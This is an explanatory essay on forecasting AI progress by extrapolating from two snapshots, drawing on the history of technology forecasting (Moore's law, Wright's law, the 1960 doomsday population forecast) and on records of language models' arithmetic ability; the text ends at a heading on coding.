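# Forecasting AI progress from a few data points

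## What a forecast from two snapshots of AI ability claims

A forecast of AI progress estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first manage a particular task. Governments use such forecasts to time regulation, companies to plan investment, and ordinary people to decide what to study or whether to change jobs. Many are based on extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data beyond the last observation. The data may be hundreds of test results spread over several years, or just two snapshots, each a dated observation of what AI systems could or could not do. Usually, the early snapshot shows AI failing at something easy and the late one shows it succeeding at something hard. The forecaster draws a line between the two and extends it.

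The best-known recent example is "Something Big Is Happening", an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that makes an AI writing tool. Shumer published it on 9 February 2026, and it drew more than 80 million views within days, according to a reply by the lawyer Ralph Losey, also titled *Something Big Is Happening* (2026). Shumer's essay describes AI's progress year by year. In 2022, it says, AI "would confidently tell you that 7 × 8 = 54", as quoted in Little Green Book of Tennis' *QUICK AS A HICCUP* (2026). Its example for 2023 is AI passing the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. SeanZoR's summary *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) gives the rest of the sequence: working software and explanations of graduate-level science in 2024, top engineers handing over most of their coding by late 2025, and then new models on 5 February 2026 that made everything earlier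 feel like a different era. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shorter version that Fortune ran, Shumer (2026) wrote that "the trajectory only goes one direction" and that whatever half works today will almost certainly work near perfectly in six months.

Besides anecdotes, Shumer's essay cites METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete on their own. According to SeanZoR, Shumer puts that length at about ten minutes a year earlier and nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with a doubling roughly every seven months and perhaps now every four. Shumer extrapolates this trend to AI that works alone for days within one year, for weeks within two, and on month-long projects within three.

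Those numbers are consistent with each other at the slower pace. Starting from five hours, a doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three, which is slightly more than a working month of about 167 hours. With a doubling every four months, the three-year figure would be 2,560 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Either pace gives a definite forecast that anyone can check later. The sequence from arithmetic to software gives no number, though it is probably the part that most readers remember. Shumer was also less sure afterwards than the essay sounds. In a follow-up post quoted in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he called a "very weird, new world" very possible and added "(or we may not!)".

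### Other cases, and the mirror image

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar comparison in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He likened OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 to a preschooler and its 2023 model GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He, too, drew on measurements, mainly estimates of how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency had grown.

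Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more casual forecast in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that eyeballing the rate of improvement pointed to very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, and mentioned several things that could prevent this. Anthropic later adopted a similar timeline officially. As Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts, the company wrote to the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems on a par with Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

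A comparison of two dates can draw on better evidence than a pair of impressions. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) uses charts to describe what changed in the time between two books on AI, one from early 2024 and one from October 2026.

People also use two snapshots to argue that progress has stopped. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, described people who chat with two successive releases of a model, notice little difference, and conclude that AI has reached a plateau. Like Shumer, they extrapolate from two snapshots, but they project a flat trend instead of a steep one.

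A more careful sceptic can cite a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Every GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 scored 0.0%, and the first models to score above zero stayed below 5%. The essay concludes that nobody could extrapolate from these results to human-level AI. That is fair, but the zeros are poor evidence that progress had stalled. GPT-4.5 could do much that GPT-2 could not, and the puzzles were too hard to show any of that improvement. Models released since then have scored far higher.

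### What two snapshots do establish

Critics of Shumer's essay have mostly accepted its endpoints. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, rated as true the step from arithmetic in 2022 to autonomous work in 2026, but rejected much of the rest. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, thought the essay read like a pitch, but agreed that language models were bad at arithmetic in 2022 and are impressive at coding now.

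The two snapshots do show that AI changed between their dates. The later one also refutes the claim that a language model could never write working software. One success is enough to refute it, without measuring ability on a scale or fitting a curve.

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the user may have asked badly or had a poor version of the system. Shumer stresses the second point when answering people who found AI disappointing, and estimates that the free products lag the paid ones by more than a year. If so, two people who test "AI" on the same afternoon can record snapshots of AI ability that are a year apart.

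Two snapshots of AI ability don't establish how fast ability is growing, what path it follows, or how wrong a forecast based on them might be. A small invented example illustrates this and introduces the terms trend forecasters use.

### One example, three futures

Suppose an AI system can complete one-hour tasks in January 2025, and its successor can complete four-hour tasks in January 2026. The trend is the underlying direction and pace of change, apart from the ups and downs of single results. Here are three trends that fit both observations perfectly.

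Under linear growth, the task length rises by the same amount each year, here three hours. Under exponential growth, it grows by the same factor each year, here four, so its doubling time is six months. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is eight hours, the midpoint is four hours, reached in January 2026, so growth starts to slow at the time of the forecast.

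| Task length in hours | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 8 hours | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.8 |

Two years out, the forecasts range from one working day to more than a working week. A third measurement might not settle which curve is right. For example, a result of seven hours in January 2027 would rule out this exponential but fit the straight line and the S-curve equally well. Extending the straight line back to January 2024 gives minus two hours, which is impossible, so growth cannot always have been linear, though it could have become linear since.

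Forecasters often plot such data on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The exponential path then becomes a straight line, because 1, 4, 16 and 64 are equally spaced, while the linear path curves and gets less steep. This is a good way to recognise exponential growth, but it takes at least three points, because any two points lie on a straight line whatever the axis.

A serious forecast also includes a forecast interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as "between 6 and 40 hours in January 2027, with 80% probability". Forecasters usually set its width by measuring how far past results scatter around the fitted curve. Two points show no scatter, because a straight line and an exponential each have two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate, and can therefore pass exactly through any two observations. The perfect fit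 gives no information about error.

The error can still be large. If each of the two task lengths in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true yearly multiple could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 9, and the doubling time anywhere from just under four months to more than fourteen.

Shumer's figures are a real example of this problem. An increase from ten minutes to five hours is thirtyfold, or nearly five doublings. Over a full year, that is a doubling time of less than two and a half months, but the essay gives the trend as seven months, or perhaps four. A forecaster who had only the two endpoints would expect another thirtyfold increase in the next year, whereas doubling every seven months would give an increase of a little over threefold.

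### The unstated premises

A forecast from two snapshots of AI ability depends on six premises that the snapshots do not contain, and people who make such forecasts seldom state them. The following sections cover how well extrapolation has worked for other technologies, and then each premise in turn.

1. One quantity lies behind both observations. Getting 7 × 8 wrong and building an app are different tasks. A line between them presupposes some common ability that both reveal, and without it the forecaster has a single point on each of two separate graphs.

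2. That quantity has a meaningful scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, explains the requirement by way of temperature: one degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the thermometer, whereas one more point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny gain in ability or an enormous one. The objection counts against "AI is hitting the wall" just as much as against "AI is improving exponentially", since both are claims about the size of steps. School grades have the same weakness. Nobody has shown that the distance from preschooler to high-schooler equals the distance from high-schooler to whatever comes next.

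3. The two dates are representative. Kumar's complaint is that Shumer picked the steepest part of an S-curve and presented it as the trend. A single snapshot can flatter too. Losey points to a re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam result by Eric Martínez, who compared the model only with people who had passed. On the written parts of the exam, it ranked at around the 15th percentile of that group, a long way from the top 10% of the popular story. Whether the 2023 snapshot shows a brilliant lawyer or a marginal one depends on the comparison group.

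4. The path has a known shape, both between the two dates and after them. Shumer takes it to be exponential. The remark that the trajectory goes in only one direction does not help to establish this, because all three paths in the table go up.

5. The causes of the trend continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* illustrates the point with a car: anyone who extrapolates its speed while the driver presses the accelerator will eventually have it overtaking light. We don't make that forecast because we know what drives a car and what holds it back. Shumer does offer causes. In the text that Twyman, in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, reposted, Shumer credits new techniques for building models in 2025 with a much faster pace, and elsewhere the essay makes much of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, was instrumental in creating itself. Kumar replies that engineers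 used early versions of the model to debug its deployment and diagnose failed tests, much as programmers use one compiler to build a better one. This is a real disagreement about what drives progress, and comparing 2022 with 2026 does nothing to resolve it.

6. The result carries over to the work people care about. Shumer moves from software to law, finance and medicine, and the measured trend does not cover that step. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that the essay leaves out two facts about METR's figures: they concern coding tasks, and they mark the length at which a system succeeds half the time. Megan Kinniment, a researcher at METR, raised the issue of reliability in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. Asked about the prospect of month-long tasks by 2030, Kinniment noted that this, too, would be at 50% reliability, and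 that longer tasks typically need higher reliability before they are of practical use.

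## How trend extrapolation has fared in technology forecasting

Engineers extrapolated trends for decades before anyone did so for AI, and enough of their forecasts can now be checked to show when the method works. The oldest well-known case is a 1936 article on aeroplane costs by Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate it, Wright conjectured that the cost of making a given model in a given plant falls as a power function of the number already made, so every doubling of the running total cuts the cost by the same percentage. If the cut is 20% and the 100th aeroplane costs $100,000, the 200th costs $80,000 and the 400th $64,000. Each cut takes twice as many aeroplanes as the one before, but it need not take more time if the factory keeps expanding.

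Wright attributed the savings to better tools and to workers' growing experience with processes and materials, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). He considered only the manufacture of a fixed design, so his curve does not predict what the next model will cost or how fast it will fly. People soon applied it more broadly, and by 1967 misuse of the curve was among the subjects of a US Air Force study, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*.

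Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, extrapolated a trend in chips, whose designs changed every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through just five points, from 1959 to 1964. They showed the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects spoil too many chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. He saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975, a 1,300-fold increase.

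Moore's forecast was nearly right. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten, which would put the result at about half the forecast. Besides extending the trend line, Moore checked whether the forecast was physically possible. At the spacing engineers could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon wafers of the day were usually an inch or more across. He argued that a flat chip could shed its heat, and that nothing fundamental stopped manufacturers from making nearly every chip work.

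Ten years later, Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the growth since 1959 into three parts and asked how long each could continue.

| Source of growth | Contribution, 1959–1975 | Moore's outlook in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | No change in trend |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | No change in trend |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100-fold | At most another fourfold |

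Designers had gained the hundredfold increase by filling the chip with working components instead of insulation and wiring, and little empty space remained. The other two contributions alone multiply to a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast that by the end of the decade the pace would slow to a doubling roughly every two years. He based this on the separate sources of growth, because the trend line was still straight and extending it would have shown no slowdown. In 1995, according to the Computer History Museum, he reviewed the industry again and concluded that the growth was not about to stop.

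Computer History Museum's *2015* describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore originally meant the forecast to encourage customers to design their computers around the most advanced chips, and the industry came to treat the doubling as a schedule that its engineers had to meet. Moore's law shows that a trend can last for decades when a whole industry plans and invests to keep it going, but it is a poor guide to trends that nobody is working to sustain. The trend also depended on chips having plenty of physical room for improvement, which a schedule can't create.

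### Envelope curves and substitution

Most single technologies reach their limits sooner. The performance of a type of engine, for example, follows an S-curve, levelling off as it nears its limits. In the 1960s Ralph Lenz, an engineer with the US Air Force, and the physicist Robert Ayres promoted a way of forecasting beyond those limits. They plotted successive technologies on one chart and drew a smooth line, called the envelope curve, along the tops of their S-curves. Penn State World Campus' *Technological Forecasting* describes this method as a combination of trend extrapolation and growth curves. The envelope curve can keep rising as each technology levels off, provided a successor always arrives in time.

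An envelope curve lets a forecaster predict a level of performance without knowing what kind of machine will reach it. This is useful because inventions are hard to foresee, while the general pace of improvement may be easier to predict. It is also risky, because the curve can be drawn only where new technologies have replaced old ones, and those past replacements do not establish that another is coming or that anybody will pay for it.

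In 1971, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric modeled how fast a new technology displaces an old one. Their model assumes that the ratio of new to old, *f*/(1 − *f*), grows exponentially, where *f* is the new technology's market share. If the share rises from 10% to 20% in three years, the ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the ratio by 2.25 for each further three years gives shares of 36%, 56%, 74% and 86%. The share follows an S-curve, and the ratio follows a straight line on a log scale.

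The forecasting consultancy TFI describes the method as one for projecting the adoption of a superior new technology. A forecaster therefore has to know already that the new technology is superior, and needs some early sales data to measure how fast it is being adopted. The model removes the worst difficulty of S-curves, guessing the ceiling, because a market share cannot exceed 100%. But forecasters don't know the ceiling in advance for performance measures such as speed, cost or the length of tasks an AI can complete.

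### Why the airspeed record stopped

Extrapolating the envelope curve for aircraft speed worked for decades and then failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about S-curves, attributes the record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, which kept propeller aircraft well below 1,000 km/h. Jet engines removed that limit.

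In 1934 an Italian propeller seaplane, the Macchi M.C.72, set an airspeed record of 709 km/h. In 1976 an American reconnaissance jet, the SR-71, set a record of 3,530 km/h. The record had grown fivefold in 42 years, equivalent to doubling every 18 years. The SR-71's record still stands. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, the record today would be about 24,000 km/h, not far below the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

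Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons: the last type of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. Higher speeds were physically possible. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had flown at about 7,300 km/h in 1967, but it had to be carried aloft by a bomber and burned its fuel in a minute or two, and nobody had a use for such an aircraft that would repay the cost of a practical version. The curve contained neither piece of information, though an engineer could have estimated the limit of the engines and an economist could have seen that no country had much reason to pay for their successor. By contrast, sales of each new generation of chips paid for the next.

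### A test on 62 technologies

Single cases like these can be cherry-picked. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to aluminium and beer. For each, they had between 10 and 39 years of data on annual production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only data up to that date. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a given year, forecast costs in later years and measured the errors, then repeated this from many starting years.

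Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls as cumulative production grows. Under Goddard's formula, it depends on the current year's production, so it falls through economies of scale rather than experience. The remaining three formulas were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright and Moore, and a combination of Wright and Goddard.

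Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The economist William Nordhaus's mixture of the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They attributed the errors to overfitting, in which a formula has enough adjustable numbers to follow accidents in the data as well as the trend, so it can fit the past more closely and still forecast worse. The mixture of Wright and Goddard also did worse at long range, probably for the same reason.

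Time and production predict costs equally well when production grows exponentially, an explanation that Nagy and colleagues credit to Devendra Sahal. If cumulative production doubles every five years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every five years, which is Moore's law. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies, so the data could hardly separate the two predictors.

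The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the trend and not just predict it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that governments have often treated Wright's law as causal and supported young industries so that growing production would lower their costs. If cost depended only on time, that support would not speed up progress. Agreement between the two laws also gives a forecaster little reassurance, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one overshoots or undershoots, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount.

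Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The likely error is a factor of two in either direction after 11 years and a factor of about five after 21, even with more than thirty years of consistent annual data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, later derived a general formula for such errors and tested it on 53 technologies.

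Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Computing hardware improved faster than most technologies, but the shape of its curve was not unusual. This is encouraging for extrapolation in general, but all these forecasts were of cost per unit. Forecasting what a technology will be able to do requires a similar unit for ability, which is often much harder to find.

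### How often published forecasts came true

Other researchers have checked published forecasts, which is a harsher test because these include expert guesses as well as fitted curves. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of forecasts, such as the method, the subject and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts had the highest share of forecasts whose events happened, but quantitative methods predicted the timing better. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

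The evidence comes from a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project began with 310 verified forecasts. In a 2012 extension, analysts gathered 2,279 more forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite low success rates from Fye and colleagues of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Their own study of military forecasts made in the 1990s for the year 2020 found an average accuracy of 76%. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score the statements from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true.

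Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted year, with a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if a working system, even one in experimental use, existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared. They also removed caveats from the statements, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available". Their scoring therefore mainly tested whether a technology would arrive. People who forecast AI progress from a trend line usually predict when something will happen, so the lower figures from Fye and colleagues, who scored timing, are more relevant to them.

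The 30% rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts. In 1972, someone forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached that level in about 2005. The rule counts this forecast as a success because it allows an error of more than eight years either way over 28 years, though the same five-year miss would be a bad failure on a five-year forecast.

This may be one reason why Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that success rates did not decline over longer horizons. Mullins checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for those looking exactly ten years ahead. Method again seemed to matter, with quantitative trend analysis succeeding 48% of the time and expert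 judgment 16%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report and the quantitative ones from just three documents. Success rates within the quantitative group ranged from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. With so few documents, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the author.

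Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found such studies disappointing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that old forecasts are often too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how accurate they would have to be to count as reliable. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. There is usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as an ordinary extrapolation, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

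These are good objections to treating 14%, 38% or 76% as the accuracy of technology forecasting. They are weaker against the finding that forecasts based on measured trends predict timing better than those based on opinion, which Mullins also cites from earlier studies in other fields. I would not make a stronger claim for technology, because the numbers come from so few independent sources.

### One forecast too steep and another too flat

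In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an extrapolation in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Their formula predicted that the world's population would become infinite on that date, which passed three weeks ago. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that von Foerster chose the day with some humour, since it was his birthday.

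The work was careful in many ways. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome obstacles better and grow faster. In their formula, population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left until doomsday, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, whereas the doubling time in exponential growth is constant.

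The formula fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But these figures measure how closely earlier fits agreed on the date, not whether the date was right.

For decades the real population was larger than the formula's. In 1987 Umpleby could still publish an article in *Science* with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula's values can be set beside approximate counts for the start of each year:

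| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The forecast began to fail much earlier than the table suggests. Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the article. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.6% a year in 1963 to 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Instead people had fewer children, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate. Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen trouble by the 1970s, even though population totals alone made the forecast look sound for thirty years.

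Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the model's lack of a resource limit. The criticism is fair, since the model's curve goes to infinity. But actual population growth slowed because births fell while food and living standards were improving in much of the world, not because of famine or crowding. The stated margin of error did not help, because it covered only uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, not the possibility that the formula was wrong.

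The opposite error occurred with solar power. The International Energy Agency describes possible energy futures each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual solar installations. Edition after edition showed annual installations levelling off or even dipping, but they kept growing at much the same rate.

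The agency's main scenarios counted policies that governments had adopted or announced. The agency did not present these scenarios as predictions, but many readers took them as forecasts. Such scenarios leave out most of the feedback loop behind the growth, in which factories learn to make panels more cheaply as they make more of them, and cheaper panels attract more buyers, including governments that then adopt new policies. Using data that ended in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar power would reach 6 cents by 2020, when coal power cost about 5 cents at the plant. Anyone who trusted that cost curve had good reason to doubt that installations were about to stall.

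Astral Codex Ten shows that United Nations demographers have repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level out, while the actual rates kept falling. Other population forecasters made the opposite mistake and extended an acceleration that was about to end. A better account of why people were having fewer children would have helped in both cases, whereas neither a general preference for steep curves nor one for cautious curves would have avoided both errors.

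### The trends nobody remembers

Moore's law has a name because the trend lasted. Few people ever hear of the unnamed trends that stopped after six years. Because of this survivorship bias, lasting trends look more common than they were.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. If 1,000 technologies each improve exponentially, and each trend has a one-in-ten chance of ending every year, about 120 trends will still be running after 20 years. Those trends will look like laws of nature because they have followed straight lines on a log scale for two decades, but each will still have a one-in-ten chance of ending in the next year.

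Some trends are sturdier than others, and those that have lasted should include a disproportionate share of the sturdy ones. Astral Codex Ten relies on something like this when it recommends Lindy's law, the expectation that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, as a default for people who know nothing about the trend's causes. In one common version of the rule, a trend that has run for *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of running for another *b*. Moore's trend was six years old in 1965, so the rule would have given his ten-year forecast a chance of 6/16, or 38%. Moore knew a good deal about the causes, but the figure is a fair warning to someone with a six-year trend and no such knowledge.

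The systematic studies reduce this bias without removing it. Nagy and colleagues forecast from many starting years, so their errors include bad stretches as well as good ones. But they could use only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any technology that failed after four years. They also remark that production rarely fell much in their sample. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that forecasters failed to predict, and they consider such omissions just as serious as false predictions.

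Famous forecasting failures are also a selected group. The 1960 population forecast is memorable because it gave a Friday the 13th as its date, and plenty of duller forecasts were just as wrong. Muehlhauser observed that people list prescient forecasts or embarrassing ones depending on whether they think long-range forecasting is possible. Neither list gives a success rate. Measuring one would require writing down every trend visible at a certain date, before knowing which would last, and then following them all.

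### Where extrapolation has done well

Old forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in accuracy, with 87% for military technologies that handle information and 65% for those with physical effects.

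Kott and Perconti think the reasons are far from obvious. Albright suggests that by 1967 forecasters could already see that computers had been getting steadily more capable and less expensive. Falling prices also let more people experiment, which led to more improvements and more demand. On this account, computing was easy to forecast because people had been measuring its progress and because each improvement helped fund the next. The airspeed record met only the first condition, while solar power met both. The forecasters who were wrong about solar power had expected the trend to stop.

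*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* rates *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies as poor. It suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to advances in science, and that watching for rapid, sustained improvement might work better. This approach will miss technologies too new to have a record, but it requires the forecaster to name a quantity and find its past values.

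A trend with a good record can still fail if the forces behind it change. TFI's example is the internet boom of the 1990s, when a surge in internet use drove a rapid expansion of online businesses, which reversed when the expected profits failed to appear. In 1999, the number of such businesses would have fit an exponential curve well. Part of that growth came from investors' willingness to fund losses, which was easier to see in company accounts than in the curve. Moore's 1975 analysis remains the best model for this kind of checking, because he separately estimated how much each cause had contributed and how much further it could go.

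Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they look, though the evidence doesn't show a fixed ratio of past data to future years. Moore successfully forecast ten years ahead from about five years of data. Nagy and colleagues had three decades of solar prices, but expected to be off by a factor of two when forecasting roughly as far ahead. I would treat the second case as the normal one.

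Trend extrapolation has succeeded mainly at forecasting the quantity being measured, and much less at forecasting what people later did with it. In 1965 Moore extrapolated the number of components on a chip. He also foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. All of them came, but he had no trend line for when people would want them and gave no dates.

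## Checking that both dates measure the same ability

Moore counted components per chip at every date he plotted, and the solar forecasts compared one cost with another. A forecast that runs from arithmetic in 2022 to software in 2026 measures a different ability at each date. Published tests provide enough data to plot a separate curve for each ability, and the two curves overlap far more than the contrast between arithmetic and software suggests. AI was already writing useful code in 2022, and the leading models still got some very long sums wrong in October 2026.

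### The record on arithmetic

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the arithmetic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They showed it some solved examples, then gave it 2,000 random problems of each type. It got every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Little of this came from memory, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

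A language model writes text piece by piece, with a fixed amount of computing for each piece, so it can do little of the carrying in a long sum if it has to give the answer straight away. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained models to write out the steps of long addition before the answer. The training problems used numbers of up to eight digits, and the hardest test problems used nine or ten. On these longer numbers, models without written steps failed completely, while among those with written steps, larger models did better.

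A year later, a good prompt could get a model to add long numbers without any extra training. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, gave OpenAI's coding model, Codex, three worked additions with answers of at most five digits. These spelled out every step, including the rule for when to carry. Codex then added almost perfectly up to 19 digits, where it began to run out of room for text. With ordinary solved examples, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. When the researchers put a mistake in every step of the worked additions, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, so Codex was following the procedure in the prompt.

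Other researchers used a computer program to do the calculation. In *PAL* (2022), the language model turned a word problem into Python code, which an interpreter then ran. The model could still misunderstand the problem, but the calculation was exact, and the method beat larger models that did all their working in text. The claim that AI could not do arithmetic reliably in 2022 is therefore fair for a chatbot asked for a quick answer, but not for the best methods available that year.

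Language models took longer to master long multiplication. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%, with accuracy falling to near zero on larger ones. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training included written-out steps. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) had reported the same pattern for addition in a smaller language model, DeBERTa, whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% at the lengths it was trained on to 0% at longer ones. Dziri and colleagues suspected that transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, were matching patterns instead of learning the method, and might be inherently limited at such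 tasks.

Newer models could soon multiply larger numbers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while its successor o1, which reasons at length before answering, struggled beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), a programmer's informal check, has models multiply seven pairs of numbers five times each. In a June 2026 update, three models got all 35 answers right, including those for the product of two nine-digit numbers.

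In the most demanding recent test, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 31 October 2026) gave language models 220 problems, which were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. The set-up lists no calculator or code tool. All three models got all 120 products right, and their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Small errors evidently still build up over very long calculations, but the multiplication results of 2023 were not a fixed limit, since models surpassed them within three years.

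If models can run code, the length of the numbers they add hardly matters. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". Accuracy fell well below 100% for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the numbers got longer, and most of the models made errors even at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code, which made errors only when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

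### The record on coding

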